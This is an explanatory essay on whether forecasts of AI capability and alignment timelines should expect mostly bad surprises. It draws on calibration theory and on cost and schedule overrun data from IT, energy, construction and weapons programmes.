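# Should forecasts of AI progress and alignment research assume that surprises will mostly be bad?

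## What it means for surprises to be mostly bad

AI forecasting tries to estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of ability. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Anyone preparing for advanced AI needs estimated dates for both, because the alignment work has to be ready before the systems it is meant for. Project managers commonly advise expecting trouble with dates, because large projects in construction, software and defence tend to run late and over budget, a few of them enormously. Whether this advice suits AI forecasts depends partly on what "mostly bad" means, because people use the phrase for several different claims.

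Whether safety methods arrive before the AIs that need them matters more than the date either arrives. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that at every stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the next stage's AIs are safe. Carlsmith thinks handing the research to AIs helps a lot, but that it still matters how long they have. Some of those closest to the work doubt there will be enough time. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the field is more than a year or two from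 knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that capabilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and asking for tools that society could use to gain time (reprinted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

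### Bad for whom

A bad surprise is an unforeseen event that makes the outcome worse for the person planning, so the same event can be a bad surprise for one planner and not for another. An unexpected delay in building a model is bad for the company building it but gives people preparing safeguards more time. Those people fear that a capability will arrive earlier than expected.

Anthropic provided a small example in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic chose this delay, so it was no surprise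 to the planners, but an accidental delay would also have set the company back against its competitors while giving its safety staff time.

Delays in alignment research hurt the safety planner, and they also hurt the developer if the developer intends to wait for the results.

This makes the lesson from big projects awkward to apply, because allowing for delays can make the outlook better or worse depending on which forecast is adjusted. Suppose someone expects a dangerous capability in five years and the matching alignment work in four, which leaves a margin of one year. If both take 50% longer than expected, the capability arrives in seven and a half years and the alignment work in six, so the margin grows to eighteen months. If only the alignment work takes longer, it arrives a year too late.

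### More frequent, larger, or biased

"Bad surprises dominate" can mean that bad surprises happen more often than good ones, that they are larger, or that forecasts have a bias, a consistent error in one direction. One of these claims can easily be true without the others, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical example, a manager expects each of ten projects to last 10 months. They actually last 6, 8, 8, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 18 and 56 months. The mode, or most common value, is 8. The median, which has half the projects on either side, is 10. The mean, the total divided by ten, is 15. Any of these could be an honest single forecast, and each gives a different impression of how often surprises are bad.

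| Forecast | Finish early | On time | Finish late | Average months early, among early ones | Average months late, among late ones | Average error across all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (mode) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 7 months late |
| 10 months (median) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 5 months late |
| 15 months (mean) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5.5 | 22 | none |

If the forecast is the mode, bad surprises are both more common and larger than good ones. If it is the median, the two are equally common, but the bad ones are more than five times as large. If it is the mean, eight of the ten surprises are good, and the 44 months they save equal the 44 months lost to the two bad ones. So two people could be describing the same ten projects when one says that most projects beat expectations and the other says that overruns far outweigh everything else.

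Whether a forecast is biased also depends on its purpose. The manager's forecast of 10 months was correct as a median but five months too low as a mean, and that error matters to whoever pays for all ten projects.

The ten durations are skewed to the right, meaning that the long outcomes stretch further from the middle than the short ones. They may also have a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes are much more common than a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) implies. On a bell curve fitted to the other nine projects, 56 months would be more than twelve standard deviations from the average, so a project that long would practically never happen. Ten projects are too few to establish a fat tail, but records of large IT projects do contain extreme overruns like this one.

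Project durations are skewed because a project cannot take less than no time, but there is no limit to how long it can take. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) models the overrun ratio, which is the actual duration divided by the estimate, as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the median ratio is 1, a project is as likely to take at least twice its estimate as to finish in half of it or less. For a project estimated at ten months, finishing in half the time saves five months, while taking twice as long adds ten, so the mean is above the median.

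How far above depends on the spread, σ. The mean ratio is e^(σ²/2), which is 1.65 when σ is 1 and 7.39 when σ is 2. The share of projects that beat the mean also rises, from 69% to 84%. As uncertainty grows, more projects finish ahead of the average, but those that don't tend to miss it by more.

Dates for AI often have this shape, since an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI that many people took as a prediction for the year in its title. In a note added later, they explained that 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work), and that their medians were somewhat longer. They therefore thought it more likely than not that the year would pass without it. Scoring the forecast as if 2027 were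 their median would show a bias that the forecast did not have.

### What a calibrated forecaster can expect

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This limits how their forecasts can change over time. Denain and Steinhardt's *Beliefs Across Time* gives the example of someone who says every Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and every Tuesday that there is a 20% chance. It can't rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays, so at least one set of forecasts is miscalibrated. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities must form a martingale, meaning that today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is.

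Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the same rule from basic probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

The left side is today's belief, and the right side is the average of the beliefs that the forecaster might hold after looking. (Yudkowsky is also known for arguing that mistakes about alignment will mostly make it harder, which is a claim about the world and does not follow from this formula.)

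In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) extend the analysis to people who report an expected value, such as next quarter's inflation, instead of a probability. A mean completion date is a forecast of this kind. If a team knows that testing always adds three months, it should include those three months in the date it gives today. Someone whose mean estimate is 2030 but who expects, on average, to say 2031 by next spring should say 2031 now. So for a calibrated forecaster, surprises cannot be mostly bad in the sense of making the mean forecast worse on average.

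The direction of a forecast's next change can still be predictable when the expected change is zero. Carlsmith, in an essay on predictable updating, describes a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader's confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the expected change is zero. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that, in general, calibration fixes only the mean of future forecasts. If their distribution is skewed, most changes can go one way while rare, large ones go the other.

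Bad news can be more likely than good news but smaller. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile on, a sign will appear if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that the passenger will see no sign, which would raise the risk by two percentage points to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign will appear, which would lower the risk by eight points to zero.

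Late projects can behave in the same way. In *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, Cook suggests the Pareto distribution as a rough model for jobs whose duration has no natural ceiling, such as one that should take six months but might take years. In one version, the chance that a project is still running falls to a quarter each time its running time doubles. A project that is unfinished after ten months then has an expected total duration of 20 months. It has an 83% chance of still running a month later, which would raise the expected total to 22 months, and a 17% chance of finishing during that month, at about ten and a half months on average. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 20 months, as calibration requires, but the forecast still gets later in most months.

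An observer who saw only the slips might well accuse this forecaster of optimism. The forecaster would look even more optimistic if they published medians, as people who forecast AI often do, because the martingale rule does not apply to medians. In the same example, the median total is 14.1 months today, and the average of next month's possible medians is 14.7. Augenblick and Rabin prove the stronger result that for any sequence of mean forecasts, however erratic, there are circumstances in which a rational forecaster would very probably produce it. One AI date that keeps moving is therefore weak evidence of bias. A track record across many questions is a better test, as Lewis says of forecasts in general.

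### Plans and trends

Forecasts of AI progress usually concern a capability milestone, a defined level of AI performance. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "Automated Coder" milestone as the point when a company developing advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A trend-based forecast estimates when such a milestone will arrive by extending a measured rate of progress. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. As an invented example, suppose the horizon is 8 hours today and doubles every six months, and the milestone needs a horizon of 512 hours. The milestone is then six doublings, or three years, away. It would arrive a year earlier than forecast if the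 true doubling time were four months, and a year later if it were eight. Real models are more elaborate. The original model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need.

The resulting distributions can still have a long right tail. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected another year of data to make them a little more confident, unless the milestone looked further away. In that case they might be less confident, because the probability would spread over more of the later years.

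A plan-based forecast lists the steps in a project and adds up their durations. An alignment team might need to build a test for hidden goals, find a training method that passes it, and confirm the result on a larger model. Adding durations gives the right total for means but not for medians. Bernhardsson works through an example with three tasks, each with a median of one week and a σ of 1. The median total is about four weeks and the mean is about five, while adding the medians gives only three. If the tasks instead have σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the mean total is just over ten weeks, and the most uncertain task accounts for more than seven.

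So a team can list every step, give an honest median for each, and still announce a total that is too short. Forgetting steps makes the error worse. A trend-based forecast doesn't rely on a list of steps, and its measured rate already includes any setbacks that occurred during the measurement period. Its weakness is that the rate may later rise or fall.

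## How far construction and software projects overrun

Construction and software projects leave good records of how plan-based forecasts turn out, because managers set a budget and a deadline before work starts and someone later totals the actual cost. Researchers usually report an overrun as a percentage, and a project that goes 80% over budget has an overrun ratio of 1.8. They have studied cost far more than time, which makes their results harder to apply to AI, where most forecasts are about dates.

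### IT projects and their budgets

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of software budgets. It covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. About half the records came from firms, and the rest came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. Most of the projects were small, with a median estimate of $700,000. The researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 projects. They took the estimate from the final business case, which typically gave the "most likely" cost and included little contingency.

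The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners expected. The mean was 1.8, which is far above 1.0 even for "most likely" estimates, and the standard deviation was 8.5. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023), a correction to the original article, reports that 1,870 projects (40%) cost more than their estimate and 495 (11%) cost more than double. The original article gave the second figure as 26.5%, which is the share among overrunning projects only. The worst overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

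A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would fit these projects very poorly, because it would imply negative costs for more than 40% of them. A handful of projects make the standard deviation so large. The two worst, with ratios of about 280 and 240, contribute roughly two-fifths of the sample's variance (the square of the standard deviation).

### Fitting the tail

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested whether the large overruns follow a power law, as in Cook's Pareto model of late projects, where each doubling cuts the remaining chance by the same factor. If the power law starts at a ratio of x₀, its density is

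f(x) = ((α − 1) / x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α), for x above x₀.

A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail.

A power law fitted to every project that went over budget has an α of 3.2. Of the other starting points tried, a ratio of 2 gave the curve closest to the data, with an α of 2.3. So the power law describes the 495 projects that cost more than double their budget, and the other 89% follow some other pattern.

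To test how much this result depended on the particular projects in the sample, they redrew the sample at random 5,000 times and refitted the curve each time. The exponent was fairly stable, averaging 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The point where the tail starts was much less stable, and the number of projects in the tail averaged 791 with a standard deviation of 485.

Two tests checked whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27. The p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the power law were true. Researchers normally reject a hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so these results don't rule out the power law, but they don't prove it correct either.

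A lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law, failed the same two tests, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. A direct comparison across all the projects that went over budget also favoured the power law. The lognormal tests used only about a hundred projects, so the evidence against the lognormal is weaker than the evidence against a bell curve.

A mixture of ordinary distributions can look like a power law, for example if small projects are much more erratic than large ones. To check for this, the researchers split the sample by project size and type, and found similar tails in each group. The mean ratio was 2.1 for public projects and 1.4 for private ones, but the medians were 1.0 and 0.9. The researchers suggest the tail arises when trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it.

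### What the tail means for a planner

Among projects with a cost ratio above 2, the fitted curve puts the share above x at (x/2)^(−1.3). It implies that about 41% exceed 4 and about 12% exceed 10. The median is 3.4, but the mean is near 8.7. As a check, the curve predicts that 0.8 projects out of the 495 would exceed 280, and one did.

Almost all of the average overrun comes from this group. If 11% of projects have a mean ratio of 8.7 and the overall mean is 1.8, the other 89% average close to what their planners estimated.

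A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but an infinite variance. Real project costs stay finite because people cancel projects before costs can grow without limit. Even so, the standard deviation calculated from past projects never stabilizes, because it jumps with each new extreme case. A planner therefore can't tell how safe a reserve of, say, two standard deviations is.

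The fitted curve still gives usable percentiles. A budget of 2.1 times the estimate would cover 90% of projects, 3.6 times would cover 95%, and about 12 times would cover 99%.

Pooling many projects also helps less than it normally would. If overruns followed a bell curve, running four times as many independent projects would halve the uncertainty in their average overrun, but with this tail the uncertainty falls by only about a quarter. Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculate that the largest expected overrun among n projects grows in proportion to n^0.77, so with ten times as many projects, the worst overrun should be almost six times as large.

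They go further and conclude that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. When they start the tail anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8, the exponent falls below 2, and a power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite mean. This conclusion seems too strong. Only around a hundred projects lie that far out, and whether a mean exists depends on the very end of the tail, but they report an exponent below 2 only for this range of starting points.

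The sample also has gaps, which probably make overruns look smaller than they are. Of the 367 firms the researchers approached, 29 supplied data, and firms that keep careful records and are willing to share them may well run their projects better than most. The study leaves out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely record their final cost. This omission matters even more for forecasts of time, since cancelled projects are never finished.

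### Time overruns are smaller

For 962 of the projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had planned and actual durations. A power law fitted these as well, but with an exponent of 3.3, which means a much thinner tail. The table applies both fitted curves to projects that more than doubled their estimate.

| Among projects with a ratio above 2 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 4 | 41% | 20% |
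| Share above 10 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Share above 20 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mean ratio | 8.7 | 3.5 |

Extreme overruns are rarer in schedules than in costs, possibly because a project can add staff and contractors without limit, while its schedule can slip by only one month per month and people tend to lose patience. Anyone who used the distribution of cost overruns to forecast completion dates would therefore expect far too many extreme delays.

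*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), an earlier study by the same group, found the same pattern in 1,355 public-sector IT projects. These projects were much larger, averaging $130 million in budget and 35 months in duration. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of the projects went more than 25% over budget. The median project in this group cost 130% more than planned but was only 41% late.

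*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One in six went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. The other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. These studies are not independent evidence, since they share researchers and rely partly on the same kind of US government records.

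Coming in under budget isn't always a good outcome, either. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about half of the public-sector projects had their budgets cut, by 75% on average. Such a project has a very low cost ratio but has probably delivered much less than its sponsors wanted. Cost ratios alone therefore make bad outcomes look rarer than they are.

Three older studies listed by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that software projects overran their schedules by an average of 23% (89 projects), 22% (72 projects) and 22% (32 projects). A comparison of 42 projects found smaller schedule overruns, of 10% for projects using flexible development methods and 15% for those using sequential ones.

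Delays were much longer in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006), which covered 106 projects at one software company, Landmark Graphics. The projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took nearly seven times as long. The ratios of actual to estimated time roughly followed a lognormal distribution. A lognormal with that mean and worst case would have a median of about 1.7, so the typical project would have taken about 70% longer than estimated, and roughly five in six would have been late. A few extreme delays therefore don't explain the whole overrun.

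The "cone of uncertainty" in Little's title is the common belief that estimates get much better as a project goes on. Little found that the range of possible errors, relative to the time remaining, stayed nearly the same throughout. Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering data, describes a version of Little's dataset with 121 projects and 882 estimates as the only public record of how software schedules change. The dataset leaves out cancelled projects and comes from a single company, whose habits in setting deadlines may explain much of the result.

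### The CHAOS reports

Software projects have a worse reputation than most of these numbers support, largely because of the CHAOS reports from the Standish Group, a research firm. Little cites Standish's figure that only 20% of projects finish on time by their original plan. *The Impact of IT Projects Complexity on Cost Overruns and Schedule Delays* (2022) repeats other Standish figures, including an average cost overrun of 43% in 2004 and a complete failure rate of 18% from another edition.

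The Norwegian software researchers Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold challenged the average cost overrun of 189% given in the Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report. Other surveys from the period found average overruns of about a third. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold also pointed out that Standish seemed to have asked executives for stories of failure, which is a poor way to measure how common failure is.

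Their lower figure fits the evidence in *Double Whammy* (2013), a review that describes ten studies with cost overruns of 33–34% and schedule overruns of 22%. It also describes a survey in which professionals put the expected overrun at just 7% in two out of three projects, though the survey's design may have encouraged favourable answers.

Laurens Eveleens and Chris Verhoef, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, objected to Standish's definitions. Standish counts a project as successful if it meets its original forecasts for cost, time and features. A manager who doubles every estimate will therefore have an excellent success rate even though the forecasts are useless, while one whose estimates are honest medians will fail about half the time. Budzier and Flyvbjerg accept this criticism and add that using these definitions harms an organisation. Standish's chairman, Jim Johnson, replied that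 readers should treat the figures as the company's opinion and use them at their own risk. This is a weak defence, and the CHAOS figures are a bad basis for adjusting any other forecast.

### Some kinds of project are much worse than others

Outside software, the size of overruns depends heavily on what people are building. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, compares energy projects. This section gives its percentages as overrun ratios.

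| Project type | Mean cost ratio | Over budget | Mean time ratio | Late | Number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 2.22 | 97% | 1.65 | 93% | 191 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 1.96 | 77% | 1.44 | 80% | 274 |
| Wind power | 1.13 | 64% | 1.22 | 64% | 53 |
| Solar power | 1.01 | 41% | 1.00 | 22% | 39 |

Solar farms finish on budget and on time on average, so bad surprises are not universal in engineering. These ratios are for individual solar farms, not for forecasts of how cheap solar power would become, which were often too pessimistic. Nuclear plants almost always overrun. Time overruns are no larger than cost overruns for solar and nuclear projects, but they are larger for wind farms.

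The energy figures come from Flyvbjerg's group's own database, so an outside comparison is useful. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes data that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues collected on 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. They also found that smaller, more modular projects go over budget less often.

Very large overruns on some projects pull the average well above the median. *Big is Fragile* (2016) gives a mean cost overrun of 96% for 245 large dams, but a median of only 27%. Two in ten cost more than double their estimate, and one in ten more than triple. Overruns also vary by region. In *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), the 40 North American dams went 11% over budget on average, compared with 104% for those elsewhere. A planner in Canada who relied on the North American average would therefore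 allow for a much smaller overrun than a planner in Brazil who relied on the average for other regions.

Flyvbjerg's book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), quoted in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, puts the average cost overrun at 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found an average overrun of only 10.6% across 26 Dutch rail projects. One possible reason is that the Dutch projects were mainly heavy rail, while the worldwide figures include light rail, which tends to overrun more.

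The book claims more broadly that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, and strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* repeats this figure alongside a mean cost overrun of 62%. These figures are compatible with a median cost ratio of 1.0 for IT projects, partly because the 91.5% includes projects that finish late but cost exactly what their planners expected. The 62% also averages very different kinds of project, such as nuclear plants and solar farms, so it is a limited guide to the overrun on any one kind.

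In the book's data, 55% of nuclear power projects fall in the tail, meaning they go at least 50% over budget, and their average overrun is 204%. Even the remaining plants must have gone about 17% over budget on average. IT projects fall in the tail much less often, at 18%, but their average overrun there is larger, at 447%.

Nuclear and IT estimates need different corrections. Nuclear estimates are biased low, so a planner should raise the central estimate and also allow for very large overruns. The central estimate for IT costs is about right, so the correction should mostly be an allowance for very large overruns. Adding 80% to every IT budget because the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost is 1.8 would give most projects far more money than they need and still leave the worst ones short.

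Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) compared IT with 22 other project types in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* and found that IT cost overruns had the fattest tail. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that the sample contained 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them IT, and that only 41% of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants and every Olympic Games in the data.

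The tail exponent for IT was 0.92. The 2.3 from 2022 is equivalent to 1.3 on the same scale, because the newer study uses the exponent for the chance of exceeding a level, which is smaller by one than the exponent used in 2022. An exponent of 0.92 implies that 53% of the projects that reach any given point in the tail go on to double it, compared with 41% under the 2022 estimate. It also implies an infinite mean, so the 453% average that Percival quotes for the worst IT projects describes only this sample, and the next sample could easily have a much higher average.

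Small samples make the other extreme categories uncertain too. According to Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, every Olympics since 1960 has gone over budget, by 172% on average, and the overruns also fit a power law. But there have been few Olympics. In the extracts that Friedemann reproduces, nuclear waste storage has the highest mean overrun, at 238%, about twice the figure for nuclear power. Oxford Global Projects (2019) had only 22 completed nuclear storage projects to study, and judged their cost risk to be similar to that of nuclear power. When overruns have a fat tail, a couple of very bad projects can produce that large a difference in the means.

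### When to start counting

All of these ratios depend on which estimate counts as the original. Suppose a parliament approves a bridge at $100 million, the government later signs contracts for $140 million, and the bridge ends up costing $150 million. The overrun is 50% measured from the approval and 7% measured from the contracts.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction, criticized Flyvbjerg's work on transport in 2018. One of their main objections was that measuring from the decision to build inflates the overruns, and they argued that the contract budget is a better baseline. They also called the sample of 258 transport projects unrepresentative, accused the researchers of cherry-picking, and described the findings as "fake news".

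In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging contractors. But Flyvbjerg and his colleagues wanted to know whether politicians and boards had accurate information when they approved a project, and a budget drawn up after approval doesn't show that.

They also had an effective reply to the critics, who had dismissed as a myth their finding that 86% of transport projects went over budget. One of Love's earlier studies, which did use the contract as its baseline, had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects, or 95%.

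Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited another Australian study, by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which most projects finished close to their announced costs. The Grattan researchers had no data on early costs for 68% of the projects and assumed that these had no early overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that early overruns are often the largest, so this assumption leaves out much of what the researchers were trying to measure. The Grattan researchers themselves warned that their figures might be too low.

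The two sides disagree less about sampling than their language suggests. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the 258 projects were not representative, and say they pointed this out in 2002. They argue that the true record is probably worse, because managers of bad projects have reasons to withhold their data. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and auditors and researchers may also take more interest in projects that go wrong, which would bias the sample the other way. Later samples by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, of 806 and 2,062 projects, gave similar results, so the original result is less likely to be an accident of which projects were selected.

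*How Big Things Get Done* measures overruns from the final decision to invest, when a project normally has a design and a detailed budget. The defence of this baseline is convincing, but the choice limits where the figures apply. According to the extracts in Friedemann, measuring from an early business case would make the overruns much higher, sometimes several times higher. The ratios therefore suit plans at a stage comparable to the final decision to invest, and a research team with a goal, a list of ideas and a rough date is at a much earlier stage.

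## How far weapons and research programmes overrun

Weapons programmes are a better comparison for AI research than bridges or payroll systems, because they often depend on technology that does not work yet when planners write the schedule. Builders of bridges and payroll systems mostly use methods that have been tried before. Analysts have compared estimates for weapons programmes with the results since the 1950s.

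### Error grows with novelty

RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, needed to know how far it could trust early estimates. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared the earliest and latest estimates of production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles. On average, the latest estimate was 6.5 times the earliest, or 4.1 times if one missile, whose estimated cost rose almost 58-fold, is excluded.

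Part of this increase came from inflation, and a larger part from the military buying fewer units than planned, which raises the cost of each one. Two analysts separately corrected for both effects and got average ratios of 3.2 and 2.4, so the corrections involved a good deal of judgement. Technical experts also rated how large an advance each programme was attempting.

| Technical advance | Programmes | Mean cost ratio, first analyst | Mean cost ratio, second analyst |
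|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Three of the ten most ambitious programmes had ratios close to 1, but their earliest available estimates came from late in development. Without those three, the averages for large advances rise to 6.7 and 4.4.

The median ratio for large advances was also high, at 4.2 or 3.4 depending on the analyst. So the typical ambitious programme, unlike the typical IT project, cost several times its estimate. But the sample is small, and the experts may have rated a programme as more ambitious because they knew it had run into trouble.

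Marshall and Meckling thought that analysts made fairly small errors when costing a fixed design, and that most of the error came from design changes. A guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, or a programme that planned for 15 test articles might need 45. Cargo and tanker aircraft, which mostly used existing engines and parts, had an average ratio of 1.2. Missiles, which needed new computers and unfamiliar propulsion, averaged 6.4 or 4.1.

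When RAND repeated the analysis for weapons of the 1960s, it found errors of about the same size in comparable programmes. The average error overall was somewhat lower because the newer programmes were shorter and less ambitious.

More recent studies have similar findings. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compared six programmes that had extreme cost growth with four that had little, and found that the six were larger, more complex and harder to develop. RAND picked these programmes for their results, so the comparison can't show how often a complex programme goes wrong. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* covered a whole portfolio, and found that 21% of major US programmes were on track for both cost and schedule in 2008. These were mostly small and had short development times. They were also newer, so they'd had less time to go off track.

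### Mistaken estimates and changed orders

Later programmes still overran, though by less than the early missiles did. RAND's *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (2006) found a systematic bias towards underestimating costs, as well as substantial uncertainty. A RAND summary reprinted by DefenceTalk puts average cost growth at 46% from Milestone B, the decision to begin full development. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) found that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades.

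Only part of this growth is forecasting error, because governments change what they are buying. RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008) attributed more than two-thirds of the growth in 35 programmes to government decisions. Mistaken cost estimates contributed less than half as much as changes in the number of units ordered, and slightly less than added requirements.

A change in quantity can make a cost ratio nearly meaningless. *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) mentions a plan to modernise 519 C-130 transport aircraft at $7.26 million each. The programme bought nine, at $255 million each. The cost per aircraft rose 35-fold, while the implied total fell by about 39%.

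*Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2018) estimates what each unit would have cost if the military had bought the planned number. With that adjustment, the cost per unit still grew by 37% on average among 45 programmes that began full development between 1987 and 2002. Unrealistic initial estimates account for about 21 percentage points of this growth, later management problems and outside events for about 4, and decisions to buy more capability for about 12. The split is approximate because it relies on a separate Pentagon database and on a comparison between years of tight and generous funding.

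RAND blames overruns on decisions and McNicol blames them on mistakes, mostly because RAND counts changes in quantity and McNicol removes them. McNicol's figures are the better guide to forecasting error. If a buyer specifies a Cadillac but sets aside only enough money for a Chevrolet, the original forecast was too low. That is true even if, as some people argue, the unrealistic budget doesn't add to the cost and only delays admitting it.

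A forecast of when the army will have a tank it is satisfied with has to allow for added requirements, which a forecast of when engineers will finish a fixed design can ignore. Forecasting alignment research is more like the first case, because a new kind of AI may need safeguards that nobody planned for.

McNicol also found that extreme overruns had become rarer. Growth averaged about 74% for programmes begun under the mid-1960s rules, and about half that after David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, changed the rules in 1969. The average fell mostly because fewer programmes had very high growth. Packard stopped the Pentagon from fixing the price of development and production in a single contract, and required more testing of risky technology before full development. The second change suggests that planners can make extreme overruns rarer by settling the hardest technical questions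 before they commit to a date.

### Delays are smaller than cost overruns, but more regular

Marshall and Meckling had dates for ten of their 22 programmes. All ten were late, by two years on average. The mean time ratio was 1.5 and the worst was 2.5, far below the ratios for cost. They noted that schedule estimates, like cost estimates, were more accurate for less ambitious programmes.

Jones and colleagues use a larger sample of 183 programmes for cost and 120 for time. They measure time from Milestone B to initial operational capability, the point when some units have the system and can use it. They report each delay as a share of the time the programme actually took, and the table converts these shares into time ratios.

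| Decade of Milestone B | Mean cost ratio | Median cost ratio | Median time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 2.83 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 1980s | 1.54 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 1990s | 1.66 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| 2000s | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| 2010s | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

The typical programme from the 1980s stayed within its budget but took a quarter longer than planned, much like the typical public-sector IT project. These programmes took 8.6 years on average, so a delay of that size is nearly two years. The cost figures include changes in the quantity ordered, so cuts in orders probably hid some overruns.

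The time ratios are also somewhat uncertain, because the spread that Jones and colleagues report for the 2000s is hard to reconcile with their definition of delay. If they in fact divided by the planned time, the ratios for the first four decades would be between 1.20 and 1.24.

Delays did not shrink significantly over the five decades, but the spread of cost ratios narrowed a great deal. The low figures for the 2010s are not good evidence of improvement, because only two of the 25 programmes in the time sample had finished reporting. Early estimates have been too favourable before. *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness* (Dews, Smith and colleagues, 1979) put typical cost growth in 1970s programmes at roughly 20% and typical delay at just over 10%. Both figures are less than half of what Jones and colleagues found for that decade with 40 more years of hindsight, although the samples differ.

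Programmes with long delays also tend to have large cost overruns. Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The weapons acquisition process*, saw this pattern in their case studies of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial products. Williamson, reviewing later research, cites a correlation of 0.57 between schedule and cost errors, so either one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

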